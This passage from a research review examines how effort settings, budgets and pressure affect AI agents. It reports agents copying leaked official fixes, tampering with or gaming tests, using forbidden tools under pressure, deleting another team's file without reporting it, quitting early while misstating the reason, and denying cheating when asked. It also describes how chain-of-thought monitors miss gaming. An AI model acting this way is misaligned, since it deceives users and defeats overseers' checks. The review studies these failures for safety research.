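| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.1% | 84.1% | 54.5% | 72.7% |

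Raising effort added an average of 29 percentage points with the leak and 11 without it. Without the leak, Sol gained nothing from extra effort and Claude Sonnet 5 did slightly worse. With 44 tasks and one run each, the figure for any single model is very uncertain. Blocking the internet may also have prevented some legitimate searches. Still, the gain shrank for all seven models, so much of the apparent improvement in problem-solving at high effort probably came from copied answers.

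Copying an official fix can add to a model's work. On one repair, Sol with reasoning turned off wrote a fix from the problem description in 15 model calls, which cost $0.19. At xhigh it also wrote its own fix, but then searched the project's history, found the official one and replaced its file with that version. It ran the tests that came with the official fix and confirmed that the two files matched exactly. This took 27 calls and cost $1.00. Both runs passed. Copying here resembled an exploit that takes more tokens but is more likely to pass, which fits the idea that copying becomes more common when tokens are plentiful. However, one run can't show that copying usually takes more tokens.

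Another kind of shortcut, skipping checks, became rarer at high effort. Sun and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to label what the agents were doing at each step and counted the steps spent on checking. On the repair tasks without the leak, all eight models checked their work more at high effort. On the command-line tasks that Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest settings, it averaged 6.6 checking steps at the lowest and 12.3 at the highest. Both of the opposed expectations about budgets therefore hold in this study, since with more effort agents skipped fewer checks but Sol looked for ready-made answers more often.

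Checking increased even where it didn't help: on tasks that Sonnet 5 failed at both settings, the number of checks rose from 4.3 to 5.5. An agent's own checks can also miss what the task requires. In a task about cleaning up a code project, GLM-5.2 passed at a lower effort setting. At maximum effort it checked more, but it rewrote the project's history and removed an entry it was supposed to preserve.

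### Lost tasks and higher bills

On Terminal-Bench, when Sol moved from high to xhigh effort, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved before. Much of this may be luck. An agent with a constant 90% chance of solving each of the 89 tasks would also fail about eight on a second run that it had solved on the first.

Sun and colleagues checked this with DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer software tasks with four runs at each setting. They counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher setting failed. Claude Sonnet 5 still gained 7 tasks and lost 12 between high and xhigh. They note that losses occurred at rates comparable to chance, so these results don't show that extra effort makes any particular task harder, only that a single run at high effort isn't guaranteed to solve what low effort would have solved.

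The extra cost is much clearer, at up to 42-fold. On the original repair tasks that Sol solved at every setting, its average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at xhigh. Only part of the increase paid for reasoning. The number of calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4, and because each call processes the whole conversation again, the cost of input rose from $0.17 to $0.60.

Turning reasoning off can increase costs, possibly because an agent that plans less has to try more things. On tasks it solved at every setting, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and it cost 4.6 times as much without reasoning.

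### Raising effort only after a failure

Sun and colleagues had agents start at the lowest effort and make a fresh attempt at the highest only if an outside check rejected the first. Every model succeeded at least as often this way as at constant top effort, on every benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, Sol's success rate rose from 83.0% to 88.6% and its cost fell by 17.4%. Kimi K3's rate rose from 73.0% to 84.3% at 30.5% lower cost, although four of the eight models became more expensive. Letting a model choose its own effort from the task description worked no better overall than choosing at random.

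A second attempt helps at any effort, which accounts for some of the benefit. On DeepSWE, the researchers compared three ways of giving Sol up to two attempts:

| First and second attempt | Success rate | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Low, then low | 59.6% | $1.69 |
| Low, then xhigh | 76.8% | $3.80 |
| Xhigh, then xhigh | 79.9% | $6.04 |

Raising effort after a failure gave Sol most of the success of two xhigh attempts for 63% of the cost.

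The method relies on a check that the agent can't game. If a low-effort fabrication passes, there is no second attempt. If an honest attempt fails, the task is retried at the setting where Sol searched for ready-made answers most often. A flawed check could therefore let gaming through on either attempt.

### Testing how soon the reasoning is enough

If an exploit takes less thinking than the real task, a model that uses it should be able to answer early. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, used this idea in a detection method called TRACE. They cut a chain of thought at several points, make the model answer from what it has written so far, and record how often the answer would earn the reward. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of success rate against cut-off point, which is roughly the average success rate over the cut-off points.

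Suppose two responses to the same question both end with an answer that passes:

| Share of reasoning kept | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest response | 0% | 0% | 20% | 40% | 100% | 32% |
| Gamed response | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% |

The gamed response may contain as many tokens and look as careful as an honest one, but its reasoning after the first fifth adds little because the model already has an answer that will pass. Wang and colleagues use the model's average score before reinforcement learning as the threshold for suspicious scores, assuming the model was not yet gaming the reward.

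The TRACE paper tested its method by training small open models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems with deliberate flaws. Some questions contained the answer, which in the mathematics problems was disguised as an identification number. In other problems, the automatic checker accepted certain wrong answers. One model with 3 billion parameters learned to rely almost completely on the leaked number. It was 75.2% accurate when that number was the right answer, 19.6% when no answer was leaked and 1.3% when the leaked answer was wrong. A model trained without the leak scored about 27% in all three cases.

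The researchers compared TRACE with a larger language model that checked the whole chain of thought for signs of gaming. The table gives F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1 and are high only when a detector catches most gamed responses and flags few honest ones.

| Problems | Flaw | Model reading the reasoning | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Leaked answer | 0.52–0.76 | 0.88–0.96 |
| Mathematics | Faulty checker | 0.39–0.83 | 0.88–0.96 |
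| Programming | Leaked solution | 0.05–0.16 | 0.59–0.65 |
| Programming | Faulty checker | 0.46 | 0.59 |

TRACE did better in every case, though it still made many mistakes on programming. The reader often failed because the written reasoning looked like an ordinary solution, a problem for any monitor that relies on what a model writes. The length of the reasoning did not distinguish gaming models from honest ones either, because it changed in similar ways in both during training.

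TRACE works best on the kind of gaming that a small budget encourages. It would detect a fabrication that takes 1,000 tokens but might miss an exploit that takes 14,000 tokens to find, because a model forced to answer early would fail, just as it would when working honestly. TRACE also can't analyse a model that skips its reasoning, as one of the small models learned to do.

An honest model also gets a high TRACE score if it solves a problem in the first third of its reasoning and spends the rest on checks. If higher effort mainly adds more checks, the score could rise with effort even when the model never games a test. Researchers using TRACE to compare effort settings would need a separate threshold for each setting.

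### How often current models cheat

In December 2026, news reports said that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat much less than their rivals. The comparison comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company Gray Swan runs on new models. Its reward-hacking benchmark covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up storage space, deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

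GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs, and GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists cheating rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

These figures are better evidence of differences between developers than of a general improvement over time. Gray Swan published its reports on Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon in the same month as those on the two GPT-6.2 models, yet Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs and Neon in 8.0%. Google's newer models did much better than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but models from the same family can differ in size and purpose as well as age. The tracker's headline figures also give only one rate per model, so they can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat more at a different effort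 setting.

Other tests from 2026 give very different rates, partly because they use different tasks and definitions. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks that required an agent to find a hidden string of characters. It counted an attempt as cheating if the model went outside the task's scope or broke its rules. Rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). OpenAI's models did not improve steadily, since GPT-5.5 cheated in 11.4% of attempts and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models would not admit to cheating when researchers asked them about it.

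*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests 13 models on multi-step tasks with tools, where agents can skip a verification step, infer the answer from nearby information or tamper with the scoring. The rate of these shortcuts ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a security company's audit, found much more cheating. It ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three prompts and had each of the 1,518 runs audited individually. With the ordinary prompt, 37.1% of passes involved cheating. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. A prompt that listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. With that prompt, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards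 probing the test's infrastructure.

How a prompt defines success also matters. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes an experiment with six leading models in which agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before there was any teammate's work to copy, 33% of the agents cheated. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% did, including agents of a kind that rarely cheated alone. A team of agents at high effort could therefore cheat more than a single agent at the same setting, because once one agent finds an exploit, the others can copy it without using tokens to find it themselves.

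## Agents that know they are running out of time, tokens or money

The wording of a prompt can change how often a model cheats, and a prompt can state a budget that differs from the real one. Suppose the coding assistant needs 15,000 tokens to repair the date function and 10,000 more to run all the tests. If it has 60,000 tokens but the prompt states 20,000, it may skip tests it had enough tokens to run. If it has 20,000 but the prompt states 60,000, it may run out halfway through the tests. An experiment can change the real budget, the stated budget or the stakes (the consequences of failing), and each may have a different effect.

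### How an agent learns what is left

A model can't see a cap set in the software that runs it, and it has no clock, so it has to rely on text that the software adds to the conversation or on its own estimate of what is left. Anthropic's countdown of remaining tokens is one example of such text. *ContextBudget* (2026) describes another, which shows a search agent how much context space it has left, in tokens and as a percentage, before it loads a new result. The prompt in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) also requires the agent to state how many tokens each step will use before taking it. Other systems send a warning only near the limit. A deadline may be just a sentence in a message, with nothing to enforce it.

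To test agents' estimates of their own token use, *BAGEN* (2026) stops them partway through a box-pushing puzzle and asks for a range of how many more tokens they need, or the answer "impossible". *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) has agents negotiate under a real-time deadline and varies only whether they see the time remaining. Earlier work that it reviews suggests that models react to explicit time signals but don't reliably track elapsed time themselves.

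### Wrapping up with room to spare

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, noticed a side effect of this kind of information when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the model began to summarise its work and make quicker decisions as it neared the limit of its context window. It sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished even when it had plenty of room left. It gave very precise estimates of how many tokens remained, but they were consistently too low.

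Cognition responded by enabling a context window of 1 million tokens but still limiting use to 200,000. The model then worked normally, although it had no more usable room than before. This suggests that the perceived limit, rather than the real one, caused the shortcuts. But it is one company's observation, not a controlled experiment with measured rates.

In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) studied a related behaviour, which they call context anxiety, using the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, so 12 disks take 4,095. The researchers gave six models from 2025 a set of 270 puzzles that fitted well within their token limits, and a panel of language models checked the responses for complaints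 about too little room. The study did not vary the real budget or a stated one.

Giving up with such a complaint accounted for 73.4% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66.3% of DeepSeek-R1's, but only 10.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 5.1% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. After the researchers allowed for the model and the number of disks, responses with complaints were 15 percentage points less accurate. Correct responses with complaints were also 54% longer than correct responses without them.

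The models then estimated how many tokens their responses had taken. Their estimates were 24% too high when they had complained and 19% too low when they hadn't. Igbinedion and colleagues conclude that models give up because they overestimate what a task needs. However, the models made these estimates after responding, so the estimates can't show why the models gave up. Asking for estimates partway through, as *BAGEN* does, would be a better test.

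Giving up on a long puzzle can also be sensible. A model that makes a mistake on one move in 1,000 would complete the 12-disk puzzle correctly only 1.7% of the time. But a model that stops for this reason would give the user the wrong explanation if it blamed a shortage of tokens.

Newer models differ in how they respond when the limit is real. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) gave four models document research tasks and capped the text in each request at 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. The models saw how much of the limit they had used and received a warning when they got close to it. They could make room by replacing part of their history with a summary. With a 64,000-token limit, Claude Opus 5.5 usually responded to its first warning by answering, while GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro usually made room and continued working.

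An agent that answers early may be cutting corners, or it may already have what it needs. At small limits, Opus 5.5 scored lower than it did when software summarised the history automatically, which suggests that some of its early answers were premature. The experiment changed the real and stated limits together, so it can't separate their effects.

The same researchers also tested removing their usual instruction to consider summarising only once the window was 85% full, while keeping the limit and the usage display the same. Without the instruction, at a limit of 128,000 tokens, Kimi K3 typically made its first summary when the window was 29% full instead of about 84%. Opus 5.5, which almost never summarised with the instruction, did so at 16% without it. Summarising early can lose useful details. At limits of 128,000 tokens and above, Kimi and DeepSeek scored about 8 points lower without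 the instruction than with automatic summaries.

### Do agents spend better when they see the budget?

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues at Google, 2025) limited agents' tool calls, such as web searches, instead of tokens. It kept the real limit fixed and varied whether agents saw it. Without a counter, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.8 searches per question when it could make 30, and only 14.2 when it could make 100.

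The researchers then added a counter of calls used and calls left, which raised success rates under the same limits:

| Task and model | Call limit | Without counter | With counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 per tool | 10.3% | 12.8% |
| | 100 per tool | 12.6% | 14.6% |
| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 47.8% | 55.5% |
| | 50 | 59.0% | 63.2% |
| Software repair, Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% |
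| | 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% |

On web research with a limit of 10, the counter raised the average cost per question from 5.2 to 6.8 cents. On software repair with a limit of 50, agents made about 46 calls with or without the counter, so the improvement came from how they used those calls. Agents with the counter probably finished a repair before reaching the limit, while those without it were still working when they reached it.

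The design doesn't isolate the effect of the counter, because the accompanying prompt also contained advice. In the web research version, the advice was to run three to five searches at once while at least 70% of the budget remained, and a single focused search at 10–30%. Below 10%, an agent that was still uncertain and couldn't search any further was to answer "None". The advice alone might have produced some of the improvement, and an agent that abstained near the limit may just have been following instructions.

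*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) found no clear benefit from showing agents how many tokens they had left. Agents that saw this number after every tool call passed 12 of 16 runs, compared with 14 of 24 for agents that did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *APEX-Accounting*, some agents left part of their $50 allowance unspent even though they received an updated estimate of their remaining tokens at every step.

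### What happens when the stated budget is false

Two experiments from 2026 separated the stated budget from the real one. In the power electronics study, the task description gave a limit of 115,000 output tokens, but the software allowed 230,000. The agents passed all four runs, compared with one of eight on the same two tasks when the real limit was also 115,000.

In *Budget Internalization*, a model could write 64,000 tokens, but its prompt gave a reasoning budget of 16,000. The original model averaged 23,400 tokens anyway, and its accuracy was 77.2%, compared with 76.1% without the false budget. In a version trained with such statements, the false budget reduced average length from 10,600 to 9,300 tokens and accuracy from 65.0% to 59.4%. Some of the lost accuracy may come from interrupted answers, because the paper also describes cutting the trained versions off at the stated budget.

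These experiments measured length and success, but not whether models skipped checks or made false reports. Cognition's larger context window comes closest to testing how a false budget affects corner-cutting, but it was a practical fix for a product.

### Deadlines and forbidden tools

Researchers usually test pressure by changing what they tell the model about time or resources, and often about the stakes too. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) ran 12 models from 2024 and 2025 through 979 simulated workplace scenarios. Each scenario offered a safe tool, which always returned an error, and a harmful one that the rules forbade. If the agent didn't use the harmful tool, it received up to 12 messages of increasing pressure about, for example, a deadline, dwindling resources, financial losses or its own replacement.

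On average, models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios before any pressure message and in 46.9% by the end of the sequence. The final rates ranged from 10.5% for o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These figures don't measure the effect of a smaller budget, because the agent had up to 12 turns after each message, however close the stated deadline was. The "time" messages also combined a nearer deadline with worse consequences for delay and, oddly, an offer of more resources, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the stated deadline either.

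The comparison also gives agents under pressure more chances to misbehave, because the score counts any use of the forbidden tool up to that point. An agent with a constant 5% chance of using it at each of the 13 stages would reach 49% by the end even if pressure had no effect. The messages do seem to have had some effect, since for some models over 90% of the misuse came immediately after one. A control group given 12 neutral reminders would show how large that effect was.

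*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) distinguishes pressure written into a prompt from pressure that builds up as following the rules becomes slower, more expensive or impossible. PropensityBench contains both, because its messages become more urgent while the safe tool keeps failing.

Pressure can also come from an agent's own results. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) tested whether agents in a simulated market communicated in misaligned ways more often when their revenue was falling. The odds of misaligned communication were 0.85 times as high for these agents as for others (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 2.45). The study found no evidence that falling revenue made agents behave worse, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction.

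### Economising, imitation or habit

A rational agent should base its effort on its remaining budget and the value of each further step. It may still wrap up too early if it underestimates its budget. Sonnet 4.5's behaviour fits this explanation, because it underestimated its remaining tokens and worked normally when its context window appeared larger. Opus 5.5's early summaries fit less well, since 84% of its window was still free.

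Models may also be imitating people. Their training text contains many accounts of people who hurry and cut corners near a deadline, so the word "deadline" might produce similar behaviour even when the model has plenty of tokens. PropensityBench's results fit this explanation, but they also fit economising, because the forbidden tool was the only one that worked and the messages made the consequences of failure worse.

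*GAIN* (2026) compares people and models on decisions where a rule conflicts with a goal. People followed the rule 71.8% of the time without pressure and 42–52% of the time with it. An offer of personal gain raised the share of people who broke the rule from 10.9% to 20.1%, but it made models less likely to break it. Pressure also raised the share of decisions that GPT-5 referred to someone else, from 31.3% to 54–72%. Models therefore don't simply copy what people do under pressure. However, safety training may have suppressed self-serving behaviour without removing a tendency to rush that models learned by imitating people.

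Training under token limits could also leave a habit that persists when the limit is gone. Kimi K3's developers gave a reward of −1 to any attempt that exceeded its token budget, and Devoto and colleagues suggest that such penalties may explain the model's early summaries. In *Budget Internalization*, the false budget of 16,000 tokens shortened the reasoning of the model trained with budget statements but had no clear effect on the original model. This is the most direct evidence for a trained habit, although it concerns reasoning length, not corner-cutting.

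Training can also weaken the tendency to give up. Igbinedion and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b on correct Tower of Hanoi solutions that contained no complaints about length. On seven-disk puzzles, which were not in the training set, the rate of complaints fell from 63% to 34%. Accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%, so most of the failures had some other cause.

These explanations can overlap, because training under a cap may teach a model to economise well in one setting and leave it with a bad habit in another. To tell them apart, researchers could give agents the same real budget, independently vary the stated budget and the urgency of the wording, and count skipped tests and false reports. An economising agent should respond mainly to the stated budget, and an imitating one to the urgent wording. A trained habit should be strongest when the budget notice resembles those used in training.

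## Whether more reasoning makes models more honest

An agent that skips the tests to save tokens can still admit this in its report. Whether a tight budget makes that admission less likely depends partly on whether telling the truth takes less thought than saying something false. Psychologists have debated for more than a decade which of the two takes less thought for people.

### People under time pressure

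Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer (2012), in *Honesty requires time (and lack of justifications)*, had students roll a die three times under a cup, where nobody else could see it. Each student reported the first roll and stood to earn ten shekels, about $2.50, per point. Honest reports would average about 3.5. Students with no time limit averaged 3.87, while those with 20 seconds averaged 4.56. In a second experiment with a single roll, the averages were 3.42 without a limit and 4.38 with an eight-second limit. Shalvi and colleagues concluded that people's first impulse is to serve themselves, and that they need time to resist it.

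By contrast, *Does the truth come naturally?* (Capraro, 2016) found that people were more honest when they had to answer quickly. Capraro assigned 1,013 online participants to one of two groups and asked them to report their group number. The truth paid them and a stranger $0.10 each, and a lie paid them $0.20 and the stranger $0.09. Of those who had five seconds to answer, 56.7% told the truth, compared with 44.2% of those who had to wait at least 30 seconds.

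Hurried people might simply have typed the number on their screen. *Time pressure and honesty in a deception game* (Capraro, Schulz and Rand, 2018) tested this in a similar game with 1,389 people, half of whom saw the other group's number instead of their own. Among people who saw their own number, 65.5% were honest under time pressure and 56.8% after a delay. Among those who saw the other number, the figures were 72.5% and 69.7%, a difference that could easily be chance. Hurry did not make people copy the screen, but it clearly increased honesty only among those who saw their own number.

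In the die game, players know before the clock starts that a 6 pays best. Capraro's participants learned their number only when they had to report it, so they had to work out the profitable lie quickly. Konrad, Lohse and Simon (2017), in *Deception under Time Pressure*, made the whole opportunity to lie a surprise. Their 411 participants drew a low or high income in a private lottery, then unexpectedly had to report it, knowing that the report would set their pay. An eight-second limit cut false reports by more than a third compared with a minute's wait. But among people who said afterwards that they had noticed they could lie, nearly the same share lied in both groups. Time pressure seems to have stopped people from noticing the opportunity without changing what they did once they noticed it.

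*Color me honest! Time pressure and (dis)honest behavior* (2024) tested a similar idea by comparing an ordinary die with one that had a different colour on each side. Players could see what a colour paid only by moving the mouse over it. Time pressure increased dishonesty with the ordinary die, where the best lie is obvious, though the increase fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. It did not increase dishonesty with the coloured die.

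Even for ready-made lies, the effect of time pressure is doubtful. *Does Honesty Require Time?* reports two attempts to repeat Shalvi's single-roll experiment, with 428 and 297 participants compared with 72 in the original. Time pressure did not increase cheating in either attempt.

*Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* (Köbis et al., 2019) is a meta-analysis of 73 experiments with 12,711 participants. The experiments made people rely on intuition by hurrying them, tiring them or giving them something to memorise, among other methods. When a lie harmed only something abstract, such as the research budget, relying on intuition raised the odds of lying by 46%. When a lie harmed another participant, relying on intuition had no significant effect. This offers a different explanation for the conflicting results, because Capraro's participants took money from another person when they lied and Shalvi's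 did not. However, results varied widely between experiments, only 16 of the 73 involved an identifiable victim, and the difference in effect between the two kinds of victim was of borderline statistical significance.

There is no settled human pattern to compare models with. The most useful idea is Konrad's distinction between noticing a chance to lie and deciding to take it, since a model also needs some computation to notice one. Shalvi, Levine and colleagues (2025) point out in *The science of honesty* that most of this research concerns people who act alone and can't be caught, whereas a coding assistant usually leaves a log that can expose a false report.

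### Dilemmas in which honesty costs money

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave language models dilemmas with one honest and one deceptive option. In one, a manager praises someone for a teammate's analysis. The person can either accept the praise or correct the manager and lose a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The researchers wrote one set of dilemmas and adapted another from an existing collection.

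The researchers tested six open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3 families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters. The versions used could follow instructions but had no special training in writing a chain of thought. In one condition, the researchers recorded the probabilities the model gave to "A" and "B" immediately after the question. In the others, the model first had to write 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences of reasoning, or reasoning of any length.

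The models favoured the honest option about 80% of the time when they had to answer at once, and less often the more they had to give up to be honest. They were significantly more likely to choose honesty after reasoning, and generally became more honest the longer they reasoned. Reasoning increased honesty whichever option came last in the question, but the increase was larger when the deceptive option came last. The models tended to favour the last option, and reasoning weakened this bias.

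In many of the cases where the answer changed with reasoning, the model had already switched to honesty after reading the instruction to deliberate, before it wrote anything. An instruction to think carefully about a moral choice may therefore cause some of the increase in honesty that seems to come from writing more sentences.

Reasoning made the choices of Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial reasoning model, more honest, but changing the thinking level between low, medium and high had a negligible effect. This also suggests that the amount of reasoning can matter little, and it gives users of similar models no reason to choose high effort in the hope of more honest advice. The length of reasoning could still matter, because changing the effort setting can leave the length almost unchanged, as Hu and Wang found with gpt-oss.

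Yuan and colleagues write that people, unlike their models, tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate. They base this claim about people on Capraro's two papers. The failed replications and the mixed results that Köbis and colleagues collected make the contrast much less certain than it sounds.

### How well the reasoning predicted the choice

If a model reasons its way to honesty, a reader should be able to predict its choice from the reasoning. Yuan and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash chains of thought from the largest Gemma model, each cut off just before it revealed the decision. Half had ended in honest recommendations and half in deceptive ones. With three differently worded prompts, Gemini correctly predicted about 97% of the honest outcomes but only about 53% of the deceptive ones.

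For 100 chains of each kind, that works out as follows:

| Actual recommendation | Predicted honest | Predicted deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 97 | 3 |
| Deceptive | 47 | 53 |

Yuan and colleagues describe the 53% as no better than chance, and conclude that the content of the reasoning can't fully explain its effect. But a rater guessing at random would also have predicted deception for about half of the honest chains, and this rater did so for only 3%. When it predicted deception, it was right 53 times out of 56. The reasoning therefore contained information about the choice, even though the rater failed to predict almost half of the deceptive recommendations.

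The cut also made prediction harder, because it removed about a fifth of the text on average, including the point where the model stated its decision. When the researchers kept the first 1,000 words, which sometimes revealed the decision, Gemini predicted 70% to 81% of the deceptive outcomes for three models. Many of the chains read like balanced lists of pros and cons. One was about a babysitter who had secretly given a vegetarian couple's child a chicken sandwich. The model considered whether the babysitter should tell the parents that the child ate it or claim to have eaten it, and recommended the lie, mainly to protect the child.

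### Stable and unstable answers

Yuan and colleagues propose that part of the effect comes from the geometry of the model's internal states. Each state is a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space. In their account, the points that lead to honest answers form a large, stable region, and those that lead to deceptive answers form smaller islands. Each token of reasoning moves the point a little, so it is likely to drift off an island but stay within the large region. Reasoning would then make a model more honest by moving the point, even if none of the arguments were persuasive.

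The researchers tested this by disturbing the models in three ways:

- **Paraphrase.** They reworded each dilemma and changed the order of the options.
- **Resampling.** They had the model reason about the same dilemma five times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
- **Noise.** They added small random numbers to the model's internal state as it wrote each token.

In all three tests, deceptive recommendations changed to honest ones much more often than the reverse, except that noise mostly had no effect when the model had to answer without reasoning. Yuan and colleagues suggest that noise added once is too small to push the model out of a deceptive region, while noise added at every token accumulates.

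These tests are weaker evidence for islands than they appear. Suppose a model answers 100 dilemmas twice, and both times recommends honesty in 80 and deception in 20. The number of answers that change from honest to deceptive must equal the number that change the other way. If ten change in each direction, 12.5% of the honest answers have flipped and 50% of the deceptive ones. The deceptive answers look four times as fragile because there are a quarter as many of them. The same arithmetic applies to the paraphrase and noise tests, unless paraphrasing or adding noise changes the overall share of honest answers.

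Another of their tests avoids this problem. The researchers took pairs of responses in which the model recommended the same kind of option, and recorded its internal state just before it named its choice in each. They then moved in small steps from one state to the other and checked whether the model kept giving the same answer. If the states that produce deceptive answers form separate regions, a path between two of them should sometimes pass through states where the answer changes.

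| Model | Honest paths without a gap | Deceptive paths without a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 83.9% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 100% | 49.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 100% | 100% |

Two models had gaps. The other two had none, although a difference appeared in them once the researchers added enough noise. The islands may therefore exist only in some models. The dilemmas in which reasoning turned a deceptive answer honest also differed between models. When this happened in at least one of two models, it happened in both only 17% of the time on average. This low overlap fits an explanation based on quirks of each model's training better than one based on some dilemmas having stronger arguments for honesty.

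If the account is right, longer reasoning moves a model towards whatever its default is. All the models in the study had been trained to follow instructions, and such training usually favours honesty. If a model's training had rewarded convincing falsehoods, the large stable region might be the deceptive one, and more reasoning would then make the model less honest. Yuan and colleagues leave open whether training created the pattern they found.

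### Recommending honesty and reporting honestly

The main limit of *Think Before You Lie* is that it tested what models recommended doing in described situations, not whether the models were honest themselves. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that these recommendations don't capture what a model would do under stress.

The coding assistant could repair the date function, run only one test, and still end its report with "all tests pass". If a user asked whether a programmer should admit to skipping the other tests, though, it would probably recommend admitting it, at any effort setting. According to Constantin's report, most of the models that the UK's AI Security Institute caught cheating would not admit it when asked, and nothing suggests that those models would have recommended such denials to someone else.

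The dilemmas also make the moral choice obvious by putting an honest and a deceptive option side by side. An assistant reporting on a finished task isn't shown those options. It has to notice that a sentence it is about to write isn't true, which is closer to Konrad's surprise lottery than to a dilemma. More reasoning could help here even without moral deliberation, because the assistant could reread its log and find that it never ran the tests. It could equally let the assistant notice that the user is unlikely to check.

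### The token cost of untruthful answers

If lying takes more computation than telling the truth, a tight budget might favour honesty. In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, Morales, Dominik and colleagues (October 2026) measured the difference on three open models. They wrote 210 four-option multiple-choice questions about rules, facts and values. Each model answered every question as a truth-teller, as a liar, and as a "bullshitter", who answers without caring whether the answer is true.

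The models played the first two roles well. At least 99.9% of the truth-teller's answers were correct, and 96% to 98% of the liar's were wrong. The models had no token cap.

| Model | Reasoning tokens for truth, compared with lies | Compared with indifferent answers | Indifferent answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-e4b | 10.3% fewer | 9.4% fewer | 11.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.9% fewer | 51.8% fewer | 76.1% |
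| Qwen-3.5-9b | 68.0% fewer | 75.3% fewer | 41.2% |

Qwen used about three times as many reasoning tokens when it lied as when it told the truth. The difference for Gemma is larger than the table shows, because the table leaves out responses without any reasoning, and Gemma skipped reasoning in 28.4% of truthful responses but only 5.8% of lying ones. The one exception was descriptive questions, such as how most people define fraud, where Gemma used about the same number of reasoning tokens whether it lied or told the truth.

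People are also slower to lie than to tell the truth. Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues found this consistently across 21 studies in *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?* The usual explanation is that a liar has to recall the truth, suppress it and then choose something else to say. In some chains of thought, the models followed the same steps. They identified the right answer, ruled it out, and sometimes compared the wrong answers to find the most convincing one.

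But the indifferent answers are hard to explain this way. Morales and colleagues had expected them to take the fewest tokens, since a model that doesn't care about the truth has no need to find it. Instead, they took more tokens than the truth-teller's answers on all three models. On GPT-OSS, they took twice as many even though about three quarters of them were correct, so falsehood alone can't account for the difference. The models also spent tokens working out what their odd role required, reconciling it with an instruction to think carefully, and considering whether the prompt was a test of their safety training, none of which a truth-teller needs to do.

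The experiment therefore measured how much a model reasons when it is told to be untruthful, which may differ from how much it reasons when it misleads a user on its own initiative. Morales and colleagues cite one analysis, by Taylor and Bergen, in which four models wrote longer reasoning when they misrepresented their own actions without being told to deceive. That result doesn't show that lying required the extra tokens, because a task that is going badly may make a model both reason longer and become more likely to misreport the result.

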